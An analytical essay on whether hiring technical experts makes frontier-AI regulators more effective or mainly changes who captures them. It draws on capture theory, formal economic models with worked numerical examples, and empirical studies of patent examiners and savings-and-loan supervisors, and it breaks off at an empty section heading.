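# Does technical expertise in regulators improve the oversight of frontier AI, or mostly change who captures the rules?

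## What technical capacity is, and three ways regulators fail without it

Technical capacity is a regulator's ability to understand and test what it regulates. It depends on skilled staff, their time, and their tools. Policy advisers often urge governments to build it before they regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because the company that trained a model knows much more about it than the officials who oversee it. A regulator with its own engineers can repeat a company's safety tests, notice which tests the company skipped, and ask for the missing records, instead of having to trust the company or guess.

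The dispute is about where the engineers come from. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that nearly all the expertise governments need is in the companies they want to regulate, and that those companies pay better. Regulators will therefore often hire experts from the industry, and those recruits may well expect to go back, a pattern known as the revolving door. Von Knebel regards the tension as unavoidable because regulators need industry knowledge to govern well, but getting it makes them easier to influence.

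Some writers see closeness to industry as an asset. Reiss (2014), in the Wake Forest Law Review, argues that it can improve an agency's information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, and that hostile relations have drawbacks too. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes want agencies to hire more technologists, including from private companies. They expect such agencies to grow more comfortable with changes that accommodate advanced AI. Nay founded an AI company, and Paredes, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), works for it. They may be right if the rules that expert regulators drop protect nobody, but a sceptic would read their prediction as a description of capture.

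### Capacity, access, authority and independence

Headcount is at best a rough guide to a regulator's technical capacity. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026) compares how American regulators keep up with gene therapies and with connected and autonomous vehicles. It borrows the idea of "absorptive capacity" from business research, where it means roughly an organisation's ability to take in outside knowledge and use it. The study found that the agencies also used resources to help other organisations absorb the new technology, through what it calls "convening" and "seeding". A small staff with good outside contacts may know more than a large isolated one, although contacts inside the regulated companies renew the worry about capture.

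Even a very able staff may lack access, authority or independence. Access is the practical ability to examine models, records and people inside a company. Authority is the legal power to demand information, order changes or punish. Independence is the freedom to publish findings and act on them against the wishes of companies or politicians.

The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has the first of these four, but it lacks others that hiring more engineers would not provide, including a statute and the freedom to publish. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its staff can test frontier models. But the centre was not yet written into law in June 2026, when Roll Call's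 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee was advancing a bill to do so. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting to the White House.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models but has no regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If any of these bodies achieves little, the cause could be a lack of skill, access or power, or a political instruction. Only a lack of skill is an argument for hiring.

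### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that industries seek control over the entry of rivals more than cash, because a subsidy would attract new rivals to share it. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have identified the article with the idea ever since.

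Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. The trouble is that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. For them, capture means that regulation moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges it has to do three things:

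- state what the public interest was, in a form that evidence or argument could defeat (a "defeasible" account);
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Neither motive nor benefit alone meets the test. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently more common.

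They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter express this arithmetically. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and *η* the net benefit below which the regulation is not worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is "strong" if it makes such a regulation no longer worth having, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and "weak" if it does not. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of zero, capture is weak if it causes a loss of 3 and strong if it causes a loss of 7. An expert agency that leans towards industry can therefore still be better than no agency, and evidence of some capture does not settle whether to hire the experts.

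It also matters whether companies use capture to add rules or to weaken them. Stigler described companies that win rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common form in recent decades is "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Both could happen in AI. A large developer might favour a testing requirement that small rivals cannot afford, or might prefer no testing at all.

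Two further kinds of capture bear directly on expertise, and neither requires a bribe or a job offer. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) defines the first, information capture, as the use of excessive information, and the burden of processing it, to gain control over a rule. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how much anyone may send, so a well-funded company can send a great deal. Each technical appendix takes other participants time and money to read, and public-interest groups with small budgets drop out. The agency is left with a lopsided record, and most of the threats to sue come from one side. Staff under time pressure may even be glad to let industry write the rule because it gets finished sooner.

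Wagner argues that all this can happen when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. If the companies don't intend it, the effect on the rule may be the same, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Von Knebel adds a less visible method, in which companies share only selected evidence. Extra staff would help an agency get through the flood of paper, and expert staff might notice what was left out. If Wagner is right, though, even officials who understand every technical detail would still have a one-sided record and face one side's lawyers.

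Cultural capture shapes officials' own outlook. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three channels. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Much of his evidence comes from experiments. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, players who received a "star" after a trivia quiz, in practice at random, got better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also reports that in 2010 an official from a bank's existing regulator told one of its executives "No, I'm one of you" when the executive mistook the official for one of the new consumer-protection regulators.

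Bargaining games are very different from writing rules, and Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. He also says that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the industry's position may be a reasonable reading of the public interest. Still, the mechanism closely fits the hiring problem, because an engineer who moves from an AI developer to a regulator may bring the developer's assumptions as well as technical skill. Identity can also counter industry influence. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive wanting to protect the environment. An agency's choice of experts may therefore matter as much as the number it hires.

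### Harmful rules, inaction and deference

A regulator that lacks capacity can fail in three ways, with or without capture.

A regulator without technical capacity can make a harmful rule, one whose costs exceed its benefits or that raises the risk it should lower. Industry influence can also produce such rules, as in an example Stigler gives from the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Wear on the roads can hardly explain the difference. Ignorance could have a similar result if, for example, a government required AI developers to publish every successful attack on their models' safeguards. The rule would seem to promote transparency, but it would show attackers how to get past the safeguards.

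Inaction is the failure to make or enforce a rule that an informed regulator would have made or enforced. Deference means adopting a company's standards, tests or conclusions without being able to check them, so an agency that repeats a company's test and then accepts the result has not deferred. Deference also risks false assurance, which inaction does not always do. False assurance occurs when official approval leads people to rely on a product more than the evidence warrants. The corporate lawyer Richard Olney saw its commercial value in 1892, when he wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss, who quote the letter, warn that it records one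 interested lawyer's prediction and does not prove that the commission behaved as he expected.

Inaction and deference can look the same from outside, since in both cases the company carries on and the regulator is quiet. Kwak's account of the SEC before the 2008 financial crisis contains some of each. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion against losses that the rules required. This was deference to the extent that SEC staff could not check the models. In exchange, the SEC gained new powers to oversee the banks but barely used them, which looks like inaction.

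An agency's files can usually show whether it deferred to a company or failed to act. Deference produces a decision based on the company's own test or standard, which no one at the agency repeated or could have repeated. Signs of inaction include an unanswered complaint, an inspection that never happened, or a draft rule that was never adopted. An observer who alleges inaction also has to show that an informed regulator would have acted, because doing nothing is sometimes right. Harmful rules are easier to see but harder to judge, because, as Kwak points out, a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy. It is fairer to judge regulators by what they could have known at the time.

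Different causes can produce the same visible failure, so the failure alone is not enough to identify its cause. Moss and Carpenter borrow the term "observational equivalence" for this. An agency may favour industry because its officials have struck a corrupt bargain, or because the subject is so complex that well-meaning officials cannot work out what would serve the public. A remedy for the first problem can worsen the second. Splitting oversight among several agencies makes a corrupt bargain harder to strike, but it also spreads scarce experts more thinly and may leave each agency more dependent on the industry.

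### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that technical capacity improves outcomes because expert regulators find faults that others miss, write rules that work, and can tell a company when its evidence is poor. The rival hypothesis is that capacity mostly changes who captures the rules, with influence passing from the companies with the most lobbyists to the companies whose former staff now work at the agency, or to a profession that depends on the industry. Both could be partly true. An agency might catch more of the dangerous models and also write its tests around the methods of the two or three developers its staff know best.

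There is suggestive evidence for each. Moss and Carpenter report a comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that three American public health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and kept more independence from industry than the federal firearms bureau had from gun dealers. The comparison covers four agencies, and independence may have led to expertise, since independent agencies may find it easier to attract scientists. On the other side, von Knebel describes the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and ethical red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens disappeared from the group's guidelines. The group was an advisory panel, and permanent civil servants might have behaved differently.

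Better evidence would come from observing what happens when a regulator's capacity changes. If capacity improves outcomes, staff with more skill or time should find more faults, or more serious ones, in the same products. If it mostly changes who captures the rules, findings may also increase, but they should fall mainly on companies with few connections in the agency.

Expert findings should also lead companies to change what they do. Otherwise, the regulator has learned more without improving oversight. Companies may also change nothing because the regulator lacks legal authority, so the useful comparison is between regulators with similar legal powers.

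Another sign of capture would be an agency's final rules moving towards the positions of the companies its experts came from after it hires them. A match proves little by itself, because other groups may have wanted the same rules. Historians long took the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band as a gift to existing stations, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker, in a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that every major interest group had supported it, including listeners. A shift that followed the hiring, went against the wishes of other groups and had no new evidence to justify it would be a much stronger sign of capture. It would also be a much stronger sign if officials consistently treated a former or future employer more gently than its competitors.

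Any before-and-after comparison also has to account for politics. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on American mine safety, which found that political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the influence of the mining industry. If a regulator gains engineers and new political appointees in the same year, a change that seems to come from the engineers may be due to the appointees.

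## What formal models of expertise and capture predict

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of regulatory capture since the 1980s, and these models give reasons for both hypotheses. In some, expertise reduces industry's influence over an agency because officials no longer need the company to explain its product. In others, expertise increases that influence because officials can find dangerous faults that the company would pay them to keep quiet about. Each model isolates one or two mechanisms, so several may operate in the same agency.

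### When the agency learns only from the company

In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty (2014) starts from the 2008 financial crisis and describes three camps in the argument over reform. One wanted to break up the large banks and restrict what they could sell. Another wanted the government to stay out, except to spare taxpayers the cost of failed banks. The third camp won with the Dodd-Frank Act, which kept the industry's basic structure and gave its regulators more capacity and power.

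McCarty models how much such a regulator can achieve when the industry holds most of the knowledge. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows far more than the other two about what each possible policy would do, and it can make efforts to regulate itself. The agency has no expertise of its own and learns only by monitoring those efforts.

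McCarty's main result is that the more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wanted. He introduced an early version of the argument in a blog post, *New working paper* (2011). This bias can arise without anyone taking a bribe or a job from the firm, so it is not by itself evidence of capture.

McCarty also finds that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will exploit what it learns. An AI developer in that position might run fewer safety tests or keep fewer records of them.

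The legislature may still do best to accept biased regulation, because its alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it alone. If the bias becomes too harmful, the better alternative depends on how dangerous the industry is without regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perfect regulation would be worth 10 to the public and a ban 0. If the unregulated industry would be worth −5, the legislature should ban it once bias reduces the value of regulation by more than 10. If the unregulated industry would be worth 3, the legislature should leave it alone once bias reduces the value of regulation by more than 7.

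Moss and Carpenter point out that not every complex field works this way. They cite American drug regulation as a case where the information that regulation produces outweighs the agency's dependence on companies. Drug companies must run trials and hand over the results, so the agency does not have to wait for voluntary self-regulation.

Hiring engineers changes McCarty's result only if those engineers have enough access to run their own tests. Otherwise they still rely on what the firm reports about itself.

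### Why a finding is worth suppressing

McCarty's agency uses whatever it learns, but *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models an agency that might hide what it learns. The regulated firm is a monopoly, such as an electricity company, and it knows whether its costs are low or high. The legislature doesn't. Unless the agency informs it, the legislature has to allow for high costs, so a low-cost firm can keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. With some probability, the agency obtains proof that costs are low. It can show that proof to the legislature or conceal it, but it cannot forge proof.

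Proof that the firm's costs are low would eliminate its rent, so the firm will pay up to the full value of that rent to have the proof concealed. The agency can make such a bargain only if it has found proof. If better staff raise the chance of finding it from one year in five to four years in five, the agency has four times as many chances both to make a corrupt bargain and to inform the legislature.

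The legislature can respond by paying officials for evidence that hurts the firm. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, trace this remedy to earlier work by Tirole. The legislature can also shrink the rent, for instance by letting the firm keep less of what it saves when it cuts costs. This weakens the firm's incentive to bribe anyone, but also its incentive to be efficient.

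Carpenter and Moss complain that the book in which Laffont and Tirole developed this theory contains no empirical tests, and that its models have limited bearing on the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. Models in this tradition also usually assume that the firm and the official can hold each other to their bargain. No court would enforce such a bargain, so it needs some other means of enforcement.

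### When future jobs build skill and when they buy leniency

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Yeon-Koo Che, 1995) models how the prospect of an industry job changes an official's behaviour. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, in Che's model it affects both how much expertise the official acquires beforehand and how far he favours the firm afterwards. An official who wants such a job has a reason to become good at regulating if companies hire for skill, and to go easy on them if they hire for leniency. Studies of career records have found signs of both incentives.

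Che also concluded that a government may benefit from tolerating some collusion. An official who hopes to profit from what he finds has a reason to look for it, and some of what he finds may reach the public anyway.

Che's firm and official deal with each other only once. De Chiara and Schwarz let the firm deal with a long succession of officials, which gives it a reputation to protect. Each round of their model has four steps:

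1. The firm wants to launch a product that would earn it *G*. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and would do damage *D*, where *D* > *G* > *qD*. The government would block a product it knew to be unsafe, but would allow one it knew nothing about.
2. An expert at the agency examines the product. If it is unsafe he finds proof, which he can report or hide. Hiding it costs him *h*, except that with probability *η* he cannot hide it at all.
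3. The government blocks the product if the expert reports proof, and otherwise approves it.
4. The expert leaves the agency, and the firm may offer him a job.

A secret bribe fails in this setting because the next expert cannot see whether the firm paid the last one. The firm gains nothing by keeping its promise, so experts have no reason to trust it. Hiring is public, so if the firm fails to reward a lenient expert, later experts will notice and report everything they find. The firm can also defend the hire in court as a reward for skill. Nobody has to discuss the arrangement, because experts can see what happened to their predecessors. Whistleblower protection therefore does little good, since there may be no agreement to expose.

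The largest premium over his outside salary that the firm can credibly offer a lenient expert is *δq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *δqη*). Here *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm cares about future rounds, and it is higher when the firm and the agency meet often. Capture is possible if the premium is at least *h*. The outside salary does not appear in the formula, so a strong job market for engineers would not by itself remove the temptation.

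De Chiara and Schwarz draw their graphs with *G* = 20, *D* = 30, *q* = 0.5, *η* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.5. If *δ* is 0.9, the firm can offer a premium of about 2.8, easily enough to buy an expert official's silence. If the official is instead honest but less able, and notices only one unsafe product in five, capturing him would seldom gain the firm anything, and the most it can credibly offer falls to about 0.4. That is less than the cost of hiding proof, so in this model the less skilled agency is harder to capture.

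It still serves the public worse. With the same numbers, and leaving aside what former officials add to industry, total welfare per round (including the firm's profit) is:

| Agency | Welfare |
|---|---|
| No agency | 5 |
| Less able official, not captured | 6 |
| Expert, captured | 8.95 |
| Expert, not captured | 10 |

The captured expert does better than the less able official because in this example he can hide only a fifth of the proof he finds. The ranking can change when capture is only just worthwhile for the firm. If *δ* is 0.25, it is barely worthwhile to capture a perfect expert and not worthwhile to capture one who notices nine unsafe products in ten. Welfare is then 9.5 with the slightly weaker official and 8.95 with the captured expert. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a government may sometimes prefer less able officials. Their result supports hiring slightly weaker experts in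 some agencies, but not going without experts.

Governments could also stop the bargain by paying experts a bonus for proof of danger, though bonuses cost money and voters may resent them. A blanket ban on industry jobs also works in the model, but industry then loses the expert's skills, and the agency may have to pay more to recruit people who can't later join the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, under which an expert may join the industry only if he reported evidence against the firm, so that the prospect of a job there rewards diligence rather than leniency.

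Under the conditional ban, a firm that wants to hire experts might neglect safety so that those experts have problems to report. The ban also requires a clear line between favourable and unfavourable reports. The line is clear in American procurement, where the rules bar officials from taking pay from a contractor after awarding it a contract above a set value. But an evaluation of an AI model may find it safe in one respect and worrying in another, which would make the ban much harder to apply.

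### When industry saves the regulator work

A firm can also influence an agency by making its work easier, which Per Agrell and Axel Gautier call "soft capture" in *A Theory of Soft Capture* (2017). The agency needs information that takes effort to produce. The firm supplies it but slants it in its own favour, and the agency may knowingly accept the slant to save itself the work.

An invented formula, much simpler than their model, shows how the agency's capacity matters. Let *b* be the slant in the firm's report, and suppose that relying on the report causes the agency a loss of *b*², so large slants do disproportionate harm. The agency could do its own study at a cost of *k*. It will accept the report as long as *b*² is no greater than *k*, so a firm that knows this will choose a slant of √*k*. If a study costs 16, the slant is 4. If better staff and tools cut the cost to 4, the slant falls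 to 2.

In this example, the firm moderates its claims because the agency could easily check them, even though the agency never carries out its own study. Counting an agency's independent tests could therefore understate what its engineers achieve. But the effect depends on the agency having some idea of how slanted the report is, which also takes skill.

Shutting out industry influence can also leave officials less informed. In Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, the industry can spend money to shift an official's preferences, and some of that spending also produces information that improves policy. The industry has more reason to produce this information when it expects to win the official over than when the official is immune to influence.

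*Policy-Development Monopolies* presents a related model in which only one actor, such as a well-funded interest group, can write good policy proposals, and it writes them to suit itself. The decision maker can respond by building its own capacity to write policy, giving authority to someone whose preferences counterbalance that actor's, or encouraging rival proposals. A government that can't recruit enough engineers for the first option might still manage one of the others.

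### A worked example

A regulator with more expertise finds more hazards, but companies may then also have more reason to suppress its findings. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine.

Suppose a product has a dangerous hazard with probability 0.2, and the hazard costs 100 if nobody acts on it. The agency detects a hazard with probability *p*. Someone then suppresses the finding with probability *c*, so the agency acts on a fraction *p*(1 − *c*) of hazards. The expected loss per product is:

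0.2 × 100 × (1 − *p*(1 − *c*)) = 20 × (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))

At first the agency is weak but fairly honest, with *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1. It then hires experts from industry, and both numbers rise sharply, to *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.6. Out of 1,000 products, 200 have the hazard:

| Agency | Hazards detected | Findings suppressed | Hazards acted on | Expected loss per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 4 | 36 | 16.4 |
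| Expert, more captured | 160 | 96 | 64 | 13.6 |

The expert agency is much more captured, but the loss is still lower. The extra capacity would stop helping only if suppression rose above 0.775. The models explain why suppression might rise with skill, but none of them implies that it would rise that far.

Even so, the expert agency has 96 suppressed findings and the weak agency has 4, so an official inquiry would uncover many more at the expert agency. Somebody who judged the two agencies by their scandals would prefer the weak one, although it left 164 hazards in place and the expert agency left 136.

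### Adding false assurance

A missed hazard may do more harm when the expert agency missed it, though the calculation so far treats the harm as equal. People rely more on a product that respected experts have approved, so they may use it for riskier work or drop their own precautions. If approval raises the harm from a missed hazard from 100 to 130, the expert agency's expected loss becomes 0.2 × 130 × 0.68 = 17.68. This is worse than the 16.4 at the start, even though the agency still catches more hazards.

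The comparison assumes that only the expert agency's approval reassures people. If the weak agency's approval were just as persuasive, the loss under that agency would rise to 21.32, and hiring experts would still help. But there is reason to expect the weak agency's approval to be less persuasive, because a product it approves still has a 17 per cent chance of containing the hazard, not much below the original 20 per cent. Suppose the public learns that the new experts detect 80 per cent of hazards but believes that they suppress only 10 per cent of their findings, as before. It will put the risk of an approved product at 6.5 per cent, when the true figure is 14.5 per cent.

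The harm therefore comes from capture that the public doesn't know about. If people knew how often findings were suppressed, they would see that approval meant little and would stay cautious. The freedom to publish becomes more valuable as an agency becomes more expert, because publication makes suppression harder and lets outsiders judge how much an approval is worth.

With these numbers, false assurance cancels the benefit of expertise once it raises the harm from a missed hazard by about 21 per cent. It also lowers the level of suppression, *c*, above which capacity stops helping the public. When the harm is 130, that level is about 0.54 instead of 0.775. If the experts were no more captured than the officials they replaced, the loss would be only 7.28, even with false assurance. Even the captured agency, with a loss of 17.68, is better than no agency, with a loss of 20.

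### Assumptions that frontier AI strains

The capture models above mostly treat industry as a single interest. But frontier AI has several competing developers, and each might gain if a regulator found fault with another. De Chiara and Schwarz note that a firm may want experts to report honestly on its rivals to get those rivals shut down, though rivals may also collude. They leave the net effect open, but expect their mechanism to still operate if an official's expertise is useful mainly to one firm, or if the firms' products are very different. Engineers can move fairly easily between AI developers, so an official who is tough on one company might still find work at another.

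More competitors do not necessarily make a regulator better informed. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), whose examples include AI, models a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology. Every firm knows how good the resulting products would be, but the regulator doesn't. New entrants earn nothing unless she approves the technology, so they recommend it whenever they would win the market, whatever its effect on society. The established firm's advice is more useful because it already earns a profit and will support only a technology that improves on the present. But it also needs to expect to win the market itself. With two equally promising firms, its chance of winning is one in two, and with ten it is one in ten. The more rivals it has, the more often it opposes a technology that would benefit the public.

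Callander and Li think this helps to explain why FM radio was slow to arrive in the United States. The dominant company, RCA, told the communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. The regulator restricted FM, a decision that required no corruption, and the public waited well over a decade for better sound.

Callander and Li's model covers only claims that the regulator cannot check. It excludes technologies that people can safely try out on a small scale and cases where firms can provide hard evidence. An agency that can run its own tests on an AI model partly avoids this problem, because it can investigate a company's warning about a rival. Technical capacity in the regulator and competition between firms may therefore work well together. Tests help less with the dangers that worry Callander and Li most, such as a loss of human control over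 AI, because a small experiment may not reveal them and a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

The models also assume that everyone knows what the public interest is. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the government knows the product's benefit, the damage it could do and the probability that it is unsafe. For advanced AI, experts disagree widely about all three. Two honest officials might see the same test result and disagree about whether it shows a hazard. The government in the model also wants what is best for society. A real government might suppress a finding for political reasons, and barring the agency's staff from industry jobs would not prevent that.

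Finally, these formal models assume that technology changes little from one round to the next. In the worked example, the expert agency's detection rate stays at 0.8 indefinitely. But AI models change so quickly that tests can go out of date within months. If the detection rate fell to 0.45 while suppression stayed at 0.6, the agency would act on 18 per cent of hazards, the same share as the weak agency did before it hired experts. If it also gave false assurance, the expected loss would be 21.32, and the public would be better off with no agency.

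## Experiments on inspectors' time, skill and discretion

Models can explain why regulators' capacity might help or backfire, but its actual effect is hard to measure because regulators tend to send their best staff to the most worrying companies. A simple comparison would find skilled inspectors alongside bad results, even if the inspectors had prevented worse ones. Economists therefore look for cases in which capacity changed for reasons unrelated to the companies. Occasionally they persuade a regulator to assign capacity by lottery. More often they rely on a natural experiment, an event such as an office move that changes one group's circumstances almost at random.

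### Less time for each patent

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve legal protection. Examiners in the United States spend an average of nineteen hours on each application, reading it, searching for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications that may show the idea is old), writing up their objections and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that an application is sound, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to refuse it has to grant the patent. A shortage of time should therefore lead to more wrong grants than wrong refusals.

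Frakes and Wasserman tested this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, using the US Patent Office's promotion rules. Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, so an examiner at grade 14 has about half the time of one at grade 7. Using data on about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, they compared each examiner with their own earlier record, so that naturally generous examiners could not distort the result. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so promotion should not bring easier cases.

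| Pay grade | Hours allowed for an AI application | Grant rate compared with grade 7, all fields (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 39.5 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 35.1 | +7.7 |
| 12 | 31.6 | +11.5 |
| 13 | 27.5 | +14.8 |
| 13, with some power to sign off alone | 25.3 | +16.8 |
| 14 | 23.4 | +18.6 |

The office granted 68 per cent of applications over the whole period, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. The estimated rise shrinks to about 10 points when Frakes and Wasserman control separately for years of service.

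The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Many American applicants also apply in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that examiners issued at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those issued at grade 7; the average success rate was 44 per cent. Examiners with less time also made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Such objections take the longest to prepare, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

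Having less time seems to explain the rise in examiners' grant rate after promotion better than the possibility that they slack off because their superiors stop checking their work. Examiners do gain the power to sign off alone at the last two promotions, but the grant rate also rises at earlier promotions, which do not formally change who checks the work. The rate then tends to drift down while the examiner stays at the same grade, by more than 5 points after nine years at grade 14. That decline is easier to explain if examiners gradually learn to work within the shorter time than if supervision has relaxed.

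Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cite less prior art and are more likely to grant patents. Frakes and Wasserman, who had promotion records that Lemley and Sampat lacked, attribute this pattern mostly to examiners having less time to review applications and to differences between generations of recruits. Overwork can therefore produce the same leniency as capture, where officials soften over long service or hope for jobs with the applicants.

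Wilson-deGrazia (2019), in *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, gives a more favorable account of senior examiners. He did much of the work, some of it with co-authors, while working at the Patent Office. Senior examiners more often approve an application in their first reply, which critics call rubber-stamping. He and his co-authors found that examiners had learned to fix applications by amending the text themselves, that this mostly explained the quick approvals, and that quality did not suffer. But they also found that examination quality differed between junior examiners and those at grade 14. They studied first-reply approvals, whereas Frakes and Wasserman counted all grants, so both could be right. Their result does not explain why the foreign offices turned down more of the senior examiners' patents.

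If an office with a fixed budget gave examiners more time per application, it would process fewer applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours allowed at grade 7 would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year, and that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra pay. This is a rough projection based on promotions, and nobody has tried the policy. Examiners' motivation probably matters too. The University of Akron's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* describes a model, built with the economist Mark Schankerman, in which patent screening works fairly well largely because examiners are well motivated.

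### A supervisor's office loses its staff

In September 1983 a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. These associations took deposits and lent mainly for housing. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the official reason for the move was better transport links. The relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned. This left only two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders in five states.

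Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure what supervision had achieved. Examinations in the district fell by 28 per cent, and those that still took place often lasted part of a day instead of several days. The rules for federally chartered lenders did not change and were the same nationwide, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare such lenders in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move.

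Lenders in the district soon took more risk. Congress had recently allowed them to make more commercial property and construction loans, which were riskier than home loans. The share of their assets in such investments rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Their total assets also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than elsewhere.

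The lenders' reported capital cushion rose slightly as a share of assets, but they achieved this with accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percentage point compared with lenders elsewhere, at a time when many had very little to spare.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They call the method naive because it applies the link between risk and failure in other districts to this one. They also found that, after adjusting for the lenders' condition and the local economy, failures in the district cost about 30 percentage points more as a share of the failed lender's assets, partly because insolvent lenders stayed open longer. The later journal version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac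 and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same main conclusions.

The obvious alternative explanation is the falling oil price, since the district included Texas and Louisiana. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, because oil was unimportant in both states, and found the same rise in risk in Arkansas. They found no such change at similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor.

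The episode also tested the effect of adding capacity. At the start of 1986 the other eleven districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and the growth in extra risk stopped. The borrowed staff had no previous knowledge of these lenders. This is encouraging for a regulator reluctant to recruit from the companies it oversees, because competent outsiders were enough to stop the deterioration. However, they already knew how savings and loans worked, and an AI regulator would have no similar pool of experienced supervisors to borrow from.

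It is less clear which part of capacity mattered. Examiners checked the accounts for technical breaches but had no authority to question what a loan was worth, while supervisors could judge whether the whole business was sound and press its directors to change course. The move removed almost all the supervisors but only some of the examiners, and many of the remaining examiners were trainees. The damage may therefore have come more from losing people who could exercise judgement and act on it than from the missing examinations.

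A near-total loss of staff is also weak evidence about the value of adding a few engineers to a working agency. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied more ordinary differences in supervisory attention. American supervisors give more attention to the largest banks in each district, so similar banks in different districts can receive different amounts of attention because of their neighbours' size. The banks that received more attention held safer loans and were less volatile, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

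### Skill, preferences and better tools

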